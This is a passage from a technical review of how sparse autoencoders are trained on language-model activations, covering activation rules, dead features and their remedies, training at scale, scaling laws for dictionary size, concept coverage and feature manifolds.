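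The researchers' solution relies on the loss averaged over all possible activations, which does change smoothly. For one feature, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{loss}]}{\partial \theta} = p(\theta)\,(\Delta - \lambda)$$

Here *p*(θ) is the density of the feature's pre-activations around the threshold, and Δ is the average increase in squared error from switching the feature off there. Training raises the threshold while Δ is smaller than λ and lowers it while Δ is larger. If the feature's direction has length one and does not overlap with any other active feature's, switching off an activation of size θ adds θ² to the error, so the threshold settles at √λ. The training code estimates the gradient from pre-activations within a narrow window around θ, a technique called a straight-through estimator.

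On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than Gated at the same L0 and at least as well as TopK. Training it also takes less compute than training TopK because it avoids the sorting step. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK was better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 at every L0 they tried. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every L0, but it damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the lowest L0, 16. JumpReLU's L0 is also harder to control because it depends on λ, and researchers may need several runs to reach the value they want.

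### The same activation under different rules

The five-feature dictionary from the earlier example shows how these rules differ. The activation for the French word *pont* was 2 times the French direction plus 1 times the bridge direction. Without any bias, the positive pre-activations are 2.0 for French text, 1.0 for bridges and a spurious 0.6 for tunnels.

The rules that keep the right features on *pont* can still differ on other tokens. Suppose the English word *bridge* has the activation (0.6, 0, −0.8), which equals the bridge direction. Its positive pre-activations are 1.0 for bridges and again 0.6 for tunnels.

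| Rule | Active on *pont* | Squared error | Active on *bridge* | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with bias −0.6 | French 1.4, bridges 0.4 | 0.72 | bridges 0.4 | 0.36 |
| TopK, k = 2 | French 2.0, bridges 1.0 | 0 | bridges 1.0, tunnels 0.6 | 0.36 |
| BatchTopK, three for both tokens | French 2.0, bridges 1.0 | 0 | bridges 1.0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.8 | French 2.0, bridges 1.0 | 0 | bridges 1.0 | 0 |

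ReLU removes the tunnel feature only by subtracting 0.6 from every other feature as well. TopK gets *pont* exactly right, but on *bridge* it fills its one remaining place with the tunnel feature. JumpReLU avoids both errors here, but if a text mentioned a bridge only faintly, with a pre-activation of 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 would remove the bridge feature, while ReLU would keep 0.1.

A better reconstruction at the same L0 is useful only if the features remain interpretable. In June 2024, Anthropic replicated the gains from Gated and TopK, then had its researchers score 100 features without knowing which method had produced them. The scores showed no clear difference in interpretability. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a similar result when five people rated 405 features from Gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

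The TopK and Gated rules produce more features that fire very often. In Anthropic's TopK run with *k* = 100, dozens of features fired on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. The most frequent features were much less worrying at *k* = 20. Since both rules reach the same error with fewer active features, the researchers recommended using the improvement to lower L0.

### The January 2025 recipe

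Anthropic's later recipe uses JumpReLU, but with a different penalty from the one in *Jumping Ahead*. With *z*ᵢ for the pre-activation of feature *i* and θᵢ for its threshold, the loss is

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\bigl(4 f_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\bigr) + \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then flattens at one. A feature activation of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.38 times λ_S, an activation of 0.5 adds 0.96 times λ_S, and an activation of 5 adds practically the same as one of 0.5. The second term therefore roughly counts the active features, and it puts almost no pressure on strong activations to shrink.

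The third term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, is a small penalty on features that do not fire. The formula here uses *z*ᵢ instead of Anthropic's *f*ᵢ because *f*ᵢ is zero for every feature that does not fire, and "pre-act" probably refers to the value before the threshold. The coefficient λ_P is tiny because this term applies to nearly every feature on every token, while the other terms involve only the few active features.

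| Setting | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | L1 | tanh |
| Final penalty coefficient | 5 | 10 to 20 |
| Penalty reaches its final value | after 5% of the run | at the end of the run |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Default learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Encoder weights at the start | copy of the decoder's | copy scaled by *D*/*F* |
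| Encoder biases at the start | zero | set so that about 10,000 features fire per token |
| Penalty on silent features | none | λ_P = 0.000003 |

Both recipes reduce the learning rate to zero over the last fifth of the run and limit the gradient to length 1. The later recipe never holds the penalty constant, so the dictionary becomes sparser until the final step. Anthropic did not test most of these choices separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

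In an earlier test, reported in February 2024, Anthropic found that the tanh penalty improved reconstruction at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but made the features much harder to interpret. Many of them fired too often, some on more than 10% of tokens, and no setting of the penalty fixed this. The June experiments with TopK made the researchers less sure that features that fire often were a defect, at least in large and very sparse dictionaries.

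### Why features die

A feature that is inactive on a token normally gets no gradient from it, because a small change to its weights would leave its output at zero. If it is inactive on every token, it cannot learn. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead at the end of training if it was inactive on every token in a sample of 10 million.

| Features | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
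| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one but only 4.3 times as many alive ones. The share of dead features in the 4-million-feature dictionary is surprising, since Anthropic had reported a month earlier that fewer than 1% of features died under this recipe and that the recipe worked without problems into the single-digit millions of features.

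These rates depend on the definition of "dead". A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size, so some features that count as dead may just be very rare. Looser cutoffs can be badly misleading for large dictionaries. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a firing rate below 0.01% as an example of a cutoff, but warns that the cutoff should vary with the setting. In the largest Sonnet dictionary, fewer than 300 features fire per token, so the average alive feature fires on less than 0.003% of tokens and would count as dead under that cutoff.

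Anthropic attributed dead features to the L1 penalty, which can stop a feature from activating before it learns a useful direction. Features also die when others have already learned the common patterns, leaving them little to improve.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a cause that exists before training starts. In some models, a few dimensions of the activations have large values that hardly change from token to token. They shift the average activation **μ** far from zero. With biases at zero, a feature with encoder weights **w** has the pre-activation

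$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The first part is the same for every token. If it is strongly negative, the second part can never lift the total above zero, and the feature is dead from the start. If it is strongly positive, the feature fires on everything. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of **μ** divided by the overall size of the variation around it. For random encoder weights and a sample of 100,000 tokens, they derive the share of features that a ReLU keeps permanently silent:

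$$P(\mathrm{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 1 the share is about one in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold 3, it is 39%, and it approaches 50% as γ grows. TopK is worse affected, because the few features best aligned with **μ** win every time. With 8,192 features and *k* = 64, up to 99.2% can start out dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share killed by the ReLU and 0.89 with the share killed by TopK.

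This probably isn't the main reason so many Sonnet features died. ReLU is the same at every dictionary size, but the share of dead features on the same Sonnet activations rose from 2% to 65% as the dictionary grew. Simon and colleagues also trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, though with thousands of features instead of millions. Anthropic had separately noticed that the more features an SAE had, the worse its reconstruction was at the start of training, and suspected that this would cause trouble in very large dictionaries.

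### Keeping features alive

In the oldest remedy, resampling, Bricken and colleagues paused training at intervals and replaced the weights of dead features with new ones aimed at activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. A later method, ghost grads, gave dead features an artificial gradient. Anthropic found that it helped a lot on one-layer models and hardly at all on larger ones. A bug had caused the code to treat every feature as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the results worse. By April 2024 Anthropic used neither method, because fewer than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training without them.

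Gao and colleagues developed a more successful variant, called AuxK. It takes the reconstruction error **e** = **x** − **x̂** and asks the dead features to explain it. The 512 dead features with the largest pre-activations produce their own reconstruction **ê**, and training adds a fraction of the remaining error to the loss:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert \mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert^2$$

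This gives dead features a gradient towards whatever the rest of the dictionary has missed, and adds only about 10% to the computation. Without any remedy, up to 90% of features died in the researchers' tests. With AuxK and an encoder that started as a copy of the decoder, only 7% died in the 16-million-feature GPT-4 dictionary. That left about 15 million alive, more than in the Sonnet dictionary twice its size. But a live feature isn't necessarily meaningful, and Gao and colleagues admit that many of the GPT-4 features still responded to unrelated things.

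AuxK cannot revive a feature whose pre-activation is always negative, because it applies a ReLU before building **ê**. Simon and colleagues found that such features recover only as the SAE's bias slowly learns the average activation. When γ was 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. They therefore start the bias at the centre of the activations, which removes the offset without extra computation. In a layer of the protein model ESM3, this kept the share of dead features near zero, compared with about 25% for AuxK and 75% with no remedy. A centred SAE with 2,048 features matched 100 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192.

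The January 2025 recipe deals with negative pre-activations in two other ways. The pre-act loss, which Anthropic found extremely helpful against dead features, pushes up the pre-activation of every silent feature, however negative it is. The encoder biases also start at values that make each feature fire on a fraction 10,000/*F* of tokens, where *F* is the number of features. In a dictionary of 34 million features, each one would fire about ten times in the first batch of 32,768 tokens, so all of them would get a gradient immediately. An average alive feature in the finished Sonnet dictionary fires less than once in nine batches of 4,096 tokens.

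*Aligned Training* (2026) changes the SAE itself, restricting the values its weights can take during training to prevent features from ceasing to activate. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, it brought the share of these dead features close to zero without resampling or an auxiliary loss, whereas about 20% of features died in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) scores features by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation. Without this change, a long activation has larger pre-activations for every feature, so under BatchTopK long activations take up most of the batch's slots for active features. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, 77.4% of the features in a 16,000-feature dictionary died, and tripling the dictionary's size raised the share to 89.4%. With cosine scoring, 28.2% died in the smaller dictionary. The runs used only 50 million tokens, so longer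 training might have revived some features.

Other recent releases report few dead features, usually in dictionaries much smaller than Sonnet's. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few in JumpReLU dictionaries of 131,000 features, without any resampling. *Qwen-Scope*, which uses TopK with an auxiliary loss weighted at 1/32, describes the number as "negligible" in almost all of its dictionaries but gives no figure. Its dictionaries cover every layer of Qwen3-8B, the model in which 77.4% of features died under a different training recipe. These results don't show that the problem is solved at 34 million features. The best evidence that the share of dead features can be kept small above 10 million is the GPT-4 dictionary, in which 7% were dead.

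### Running the training at scale

The largest SAEs do not fit on one accelerator, the type of chip used to train neural networks. Anthropic has not disclosed the width of Sonnet's residual stream. If the stream had 4,096 dimensions, an SAE with 34 million features would have 275 billion weights, which take up 1.1 terabytes at four bytes each. Adam stores two more numbers per weight, which brings the total to 3.3 terabytes.

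Engineers can split SAE training across accelerators in two ways. In data parallelism, each accelerator has a full copy of the SAE and processes part of the batch, and the accelerators must combine their gradients for every weight. In tensor parallelism, each accelerator holds some of the features and computes their contribution to the reconstruction. The accelerators then exchange only these partial reconstructions, which are far smaller than the gradients.

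*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, using tensor parallelism for all but the smallest size. Data parallelism worked better for the smallest SAEs, which had about 16,000 features, because copying activations to the chips took longer than the update itself. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to train on a batch of 4,096 tokens, so 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours.

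With TopK, the *k* largest pre-activations can be on any accelerator, so the accelerators have to compare candidates before they can continue. Gao and colleagues split their 16-million-feature SAE into 512 parts and used batches of 131,072 tokens to reduce the time lost to communication. They also wrote code that skips features that are zero. This can make training at most six times faster, because the encoder still has to compute every pre-activation to find the largest ones.

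Storing the activations takes far more space than storing the SAE. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from one place in one layer filled about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20,000 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than running the language model again to regenerate them. Generating activations during training makes more sense for a team that has little disk space, or that already knows its settings and needs only one run.

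Shuffling that much data is difficult. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes how the company first split the shuffle into several jobs that each read the entire dataset, which took days for 100 terabytes. The company replaced this with a method that works in passes. Each job reads a different part of the data, shuffles it in memory and divides it among 100 files. The first files from all the jobs make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the next hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth then needs its own shuffle. If a machine can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, one pass can shuffle 100 gigabytes, two can shuffle 10 terabytes and three can shuffle a petabyte.

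It is unclear whether a complete shuffle is necessary. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled only within groups of about a million activations and guessed that a complete shuffle would not help much, but did not test this.

The data also has to arrive fast enough to keep up with training. Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than a gibibyte per second, because each update takes little time and each activation is a long list of numbers. Lieberum and colleagues therefore had several training runs share the same servers, which read each batch from disk once and kept it in memory for all of them. Runs that fell behind could fetch the batches they had missed.

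Smaller projects can use much less compute. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three Qwen3 chat models with 14 GPUs. They used JumpReLU, batches of 20,480 tokens and a penalty that steers L0 towards a chosen target, so they didn't have to search for the right λ.

### Signs of a failed run

Passing a sample of activations through the SAE before training shows how many features never activate on that sample. A high share suggests that the average activation is far from zero. Subtracting this average, or centring, is not enough if a few directions hold nearly all the variance. In the genomic model Evo 1, where four of 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance, Simon and colleagues found that 73% of features were still dead at the start of training after centring. Rescaling the activations to have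 equal variance in every direction removed the problem.

During training, a sudden jump in the loss suggests that the learning rate is too high. Gao and colleagues had to limit the gradient to keep their GPT-4 runs stable. Their auxiliary loss also occasionally returned an invalid number, which they set to zero to avoid ruining the run. The number of dead features is worth plotting too. In their GPT-2 tests with AuxK or a copied encoder, this number rose early and then generally fell, so a number that keeps rising is a warning. With JumpReLU, an L0 that stays high may mean that the window for estimating gradients is too narrow. Lieberum and colleagues found that too narrow a window made the estimates so noisy that the thresholds did not train.

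L0 alone is an unreliable measure of whether one run is better than another. Anthropic saw cases where halving the number of features and training for twice as long changed both parts of the loss by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%.

A histogram of firing rates can reveal failures that don't show up in the loss. A few features that fire on more than 10% of tokens are normal, but a group of them is worth checking. In the JumpReLU dictionaries of 131,000 features, fewer than 0.06% of features, or about 80, fired that often. A large group of features that almost never fire is a more serious problem. Most features in Anthropic's widest early dictionaries fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Their encoder weights all pointed in nearly the same direction, while their decoder vectors looked random. Anthropic concluded that these features had never learned a useful direction, and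 that training had pushed their encoder weights towards whatever kept them from firing.

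## Deciding how many features to learn

Nobody knows how many features the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet contains. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate and could not tell whether they had found them all, so they trained dictionaries of three sizes on the same activations and examined what the larger ones added.

Training several sizes also saves compute, because researchers can use small runs to choose the settings for a large run that they have the resources to do only once. A large dictionary also takes more work after training, since researchers have to store it, run it and describe its features. A smaller one is often enough. Google offers dictionaries of up to a million features for a Gemma 3 model on its download page, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, but generally recommends those with 64,000 or 256,000.

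### Splitting a budget between features and steps

Each training step costs more as the dictionary grows. If the width of the residual stream and the batch size stay fixed, the compute *C* for training *F* features over *S* steps is

$$C \propto F \times S$$

At the same batch size, one training step for Sonnet's largest dictionary takes 32 times as much compute as one for the smallest, so learning more features with a fixed amount of compute means training for fewer steps. Extra steps bring little improvement when the dictionary has too few features, but training for too few steps leaves the features only partly trained.

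To find the best balance, Templeton and colleagues compared dictionaries by their training loss with λ = 5. In their experience, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have more interpretable features, a lower L0 and fewer dead features, though the team had little confidence that this was the best measure.

They then trained SAEs with many combinations of features and steps, holding the learning rate and other settings fixed, and noted which combination gave the lowest loss for each budget. That lowest loss fell roughly as a power law of compute, so each tenfold increase in the budget cut it by about the same percentage. The best number of features and the best number of steps also followed power laws:

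$$F_{\mathrm{best}} \propto C^{\,p}, \qquad S_{\mathrm{best}} \propto C^{\,q}, \qquad p + q = 1$$

The exponents must add up to one because the number of features times the number of training steps gives the compute budget. At the budgets Anthropic tested, *p* was somewhat larger than *q*. If *p* were 0.6, a team with 100 times the compute should train about 16 times as many features for about 6 times as many steps. The researchers caution that this trend may change at higher budgets.

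After the first sweep, the researchers tried several learning rates at the best settings for different compute budgets. The best rate fell roughly as a power law as compute increased, and they extrapolated this trend to choose rates for the larger runs.

### Size and sparsity in the GPT-4 dictionaries

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI began with the same kind of sweep, which Anthropic (2024) had described in a research note that April. They measured error as the share of variance that the reconstruction missed, and compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining had used. Their fit was

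$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

The exponent is so small that halving the second term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. If the formula held up to *C* = 1, far beyond any of the runs, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still leave about 15% of the variance unexplained.

Gao and colleagues were not satisfied with this approach, because people use an SAE for its features, and a larger dictionary can reach a lower error without having better ones. The researchers therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, which shows the best reconstruction that each size can reach. For *n* features, of which *k* are active on each token, they fitted a joint law that can be written as

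$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017\,+\,0.042\ln k)} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when more features are active. The second term does not depend on the size of the dictionary at all. With the published constants, the formula gives these shares of variance missed:

| Features | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 51% | 43% |
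| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| unlimited | 20% | 18% |

Starting from 16,384 features and *k* = 32, making the dictionary eight times larger helps only slightly more than quadrupling *k*, the number of active features. In GPT-2, a higher *k* made features harder to explain by simple token patterns, but the features matched known properties of text better and each one affected fewer of the model's possible next tokens.

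The bottom row is a lower limit for any dictionary of this kind. Gao and colleagues, who had not expected such a limit, suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that follows no pattern and is very hard to model with a list of directions. The law applies only while *k* is small compared with the width of the residual stream, since reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches that width.

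Larger dictionaries also need more data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to settle grew roughly as *n*^0.65. A dictionary ten times as large therefore needed about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute. With *k* fixed, each feature in the larger dictionary would be active on fewer than half as many training tokens. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because the amount of data each feature learns from would approach zero.

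Their largest run, with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, stopped before this point of convergence because they lacked the compute. They left it out of the runs used to fit the joint law, so the law remains untested at that size. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at a fixed *k*, and that the error falls more slowly for these models as the dictionary grows.

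Better reconstruction usually came with better features. Gao and colleagues tested how well the best single feature could perform each of 61 classification tasks, such as recognising a text's sentiment or language. In GPT-2, larger dictionaries generally scored higher. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found an exception. When they replaced the outputs of attention layers with a dictionary's reconstructions, a 65,000-feature dictionary preserved the model's predictions less consistently from layer to layer than a 16,000-feature one with the same L0. They suspect that the larger dictionary split stable features into less consistent pieces.

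### Which concepts get a feature of their own

Reconstruction error does not show which concepts a dictionary contains. Templeton and colleagues investigated this with concepts from four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They used 100 to 200 concepts per category, choosing ones that a single word names with little ambiguity and that range from common to rare in text. For each concept, they followed the same procedure:

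1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept, in the style of "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token.
2. They took the five features with the highest activations and had Sonnet write a description of what each one fires on.
3. A person judged whether any description specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to.

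Under the judge's strict standard, a feature for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would not count as a Feynman feature, but one for those physicists, "especially" Feynman, would just pass.

The researchers measured how common each concept was by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead, whose name is also a verb.

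Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a feature, and elements that it mentioned rarely or never did not. In all four categories, larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed was similar. That frequency depended on the number of alive features, *A*. A concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency *f* slightly below one over *A*:

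$$f_{50\%} \lesssim \frac{1}{A}$$

When the researchers rescaled the concepts' frequencies by each dictionary's number of alive features, the three curves nearly coincided. The chance that a dictionary had a feature for a concept rose along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of the concept's frequency, so concepts near the threshold might or might not get a feature.

The largest Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million alive features, which puts the threshold at slightly less than one mention in 12 million tokens, or about 80 mentions per billion. Suppose one vegetable appears in the text 1,000 times per billion tokens and another appears 10 times. The first is 12 times as common as the threshold and very probably has its own feature, while the second is about one-eighth as common as the threshold and probably doesn't. In the smallest dictionary, with about 1 million alive features, even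 the more common vegetable would have only about an even chance of having its own feature.

By the same rule, learning a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion alive features. Because some features die, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion features in total if 35% stayed alive, as in the 34-million-feature run, or about 1.1 billion if 93% did, as in OpenAI's largest run.

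The rule has only been tested on things with names. Counting the word "zucchini" is a reasonable way to measure how often text mentions zucchini, but no such count exists for sarcasm or for a type of programming error. The test could also miss a feature, because the judge would record a concept as missing if Sonnet's description left it out or if the right feature had only the sixth-highest activation.

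### What a missing feature means

A concept might lack a feature because the SAE rarely saw it, or because Sonnet itself rarely saw it and never learned it well. The frequency data can't separate these explanations, since the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's. But the model's ignorance is not always the reason. Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found features in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

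The reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. When both are active, together they specify New York City, even though a search of the dictionary would find no feature for it.

This limits what anyone can conclude from a failed search. It also complicates the idea of a complete dictionary, because a few general features or many specific ones can describe the same information. Templeton and colleagues question whether finding "all the features" is the right way to think about the problem.

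### The cost of a complete dictionary

Templeton and colleagues think they probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contains. They expect that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, and they conclude that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, as they assume, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features, and compute must grow with the square of that number. Going from 11.7 million alive features to a billion is an 85-fold increase. At the same share of dead features, it would take 85 times as much data and about 7,300 times as much compute for one layer. If data instead grew at the slower rate that Gao and colleagues measured, compute for that layer would increase about 1,500-fold.

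Storage would also be a problem. With 4,096 dimensions, as assumed earlier, the weights for a billion features would take up 33 terabytes, compared with 1.1 terabytes for the dictionary of 34 million features.

These figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The largest of the three Sonnet dictionaries has 11 times as many alive features as the smallest, and a billion features would be another 85 times as many. The claim about total compute is also a judgement, since it depends on a number of features that nobody has estimated. But the conclusion doesn't require a precise number, because a model trained on trillions of tokens has seen many things that occur less than once in a billion tokens. According to the rule, most of these are too rare for any dictionary trained so far to have learned features for them.

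Both groups suggest using a mixture of experts, which divides the SAE into parts and runs only some of them on each token, so additional features would take less compute. Templeton and colleagues also hope that information about which parts of an activation affect the model's output could help an SAE learn rare features from less data.

### New concepts or finer coverage of old ones

All of these estimates assume that a larger dictionary uses its extra features for new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe how this could fail. Feature manifolds are curves or surfaces in activation space instead of single directions, such as the circles that weekdays and months form. An SAE can keep using extra features to cover such a shape ever more finely, which Michaud and colleagues call tiling. This is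 unrelated to the "tiles" that massive activations produce.

A circle of radius one shows how tiling can lower an SAE's loss. Four features, pointing right, left, up and down, can reconstruct every point. But to reconstruct the point halfway between right and up, at about (0.71, 0.71), two features must each have an activation of about 0.71, for a total of about 1.41. A feature pointing straight at it needs an activation of only 1, so the L1 penalty is lower. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until the SAEs had dozens of features, each active on a short arc, even though we learn nothing new about the circle from the extra features.

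In a real model, those features could have gone to rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of allocation. If concept *i* appears with frequency *pᵢ*, and the loss on it is *Lᵢ* when the SAE devotes *nᵢ* features to it, training should minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where *N* is the size of the dictionary. This assumes that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular parts of the space. The researchers acknowledge that neither is true in practice.

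If every concept is a single direction with a fixed strength, one feature is enough for each. The best dictionary then covers the *N* most common concepts, which fits the pattern in Sonnet. Manifolds change the result. Suppose that the frequency of the *i*-th most common concept falls as *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on each concept falls as *n*^−β when it gets *n* features. Training should add features to each concept until one more would help equally everywhere, which gives

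$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to *N*. If α is larger, common manifolds take up most of the dictionary, and the number of concepts found grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, multiplying the number of features by ten would multiply the number of concepts found by only five.

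A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common concept was a manifold, every other concept needed just one feature, and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts, because the other 97 million features all represented the manifold.

In the β = 0.05 case, the three-millionth concept is about 5 billion times rarer than the manifold. Adding one more feature to the 97 million already on the manifold lowers the loss there by about one part in 5 billion. This equals the gain from learning the three-millionth concept, so moving features from the manifold to rarer concepts would not lower the SAE's total loss.

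### Whether real dictionaries do this

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. To estimate α, they ranked the features of two Gemma 2 dictionaries by how often they fire. The firing rates fell with rank as power laws with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, and their model would then predict no runaway tiling. The estimate is uncertain either way, because the firing rates of learned features may differ from the frequencies of the underlying concepts.

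The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, it was about 0.05, and the SAE could add at least 10,000 features before the loss levelled off. Real features usually vary in strength as well as direction. When Michaud and colleagues let the points lie at different distances from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This result held for SAEs with an L1 penalty and for JumpReLU SAEs. They consider it the best argument that manifolds are harmless.

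If real SAEs were tiling heavily, many features should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Few did in dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. The researchers examined these features in one dictionary and found that every neighbour was dead. Many of the live features fired on single digits or letters, so the SAE may have begun to tile something before one feature in each pair died. In the image model Inception-v1, a larger share of features had very close neighbours, but these could simply be duplicates.

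Sonnet's coverage results don't settle whether tiling occurs, although they look like evidence against it because the larger dictionaries did find rarer concepts. The model of Michaud and colleagues implies that the threshold frequency falls as *N*^−(1+α) without tiling and as *N*^−(1+β) with it. The threshold in Sonnet fell roughly as 1/*N*, which would fit either a small α or a small β.

A more direct approach is to look for concepts that appear only in the larger dictionary. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, compared dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The larger one had a feature that fired only on Brexit, while the closest feature in the smaller one responded to historical movements in general. They take this as evidence that larger dictionaries learn new features and not just common combinations of existing ones. But this is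 only one example, and the Brexit feature could also be a narrower piece of the general one.

### What "millions of features" means

Since the Sonnet and GPT-4 studies, most teams have covered many layers with smaller dictionaries. They usually make the size a multiple of the residual stream's width, such as 8 and 32 times in *Llama Scope*, or 16 and 64 times in *Qwen-Scope*. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches, with small and medium-sized dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models and a wider range of sizes at four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through). It includes million-feature dictionaries only for the residual stream at those four depths.

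| Release | Layers | Features per dictionary | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | the middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | one, five-sixths of the way through | up to 16 million | 32 to 512 in the scaling runs |
| Llama Scope (2024) | all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B | 32,000 and 128,000 | about 50 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025), full coverage | all layers of five Gemma 3 models | 16,000 and 256,000 | 10 and 100 |
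| Gemma Scope 2 (2025), selected layers | four layers of each model | 16,000 to 1 million | 10, 50 and 150 |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | all layers of seven Qwen models | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs (2026) | all layers of Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, the first nine of 8B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 80 and 160 |

For Sonnet and GPT-4, "millions of features" describes a single dictionary at one point in the model. In other work it can be the total across many dictionaries. *Llama Scope* has "millions of features" in its full title, but none of its 256 dictionaries has more than about 131,000. Together they have about 21 million, across 32 layers, four recording points per layer and two sizes. The Qwen3-Instruct paper by He and colleagues, a different team, also has "millions" in its title. One set of its dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B has about 6.9 million features in total, across 28 layers,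 three recording points and both sizes.

By this way of counting, *Qwen-Scope* has about 37 million features, more than the largest Sonnet dictionary, but they are spread over seven models, and most layers have two dictionaries that differ only in L0. If the coverage rule for Sonnet also holds for these models, the rarest concepts a user can expect to find depend on the size of a single dictionary. With 128,000 alive features, the threshold would be about one mention in 128,000 tokens, roughly 90 times the threshold frequency for Sonnet's largest dictionary.

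Adding up features across layers also counts many concepts more than once. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a dictionary spanning several layers by combining features from single-layer ones, many of the features they selected from different layers represented roughly the same concept. They had to change the procedure so that choosing a feature from an early layer ruled out the most similar features in later layers.

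## Labelling features and checking the labels

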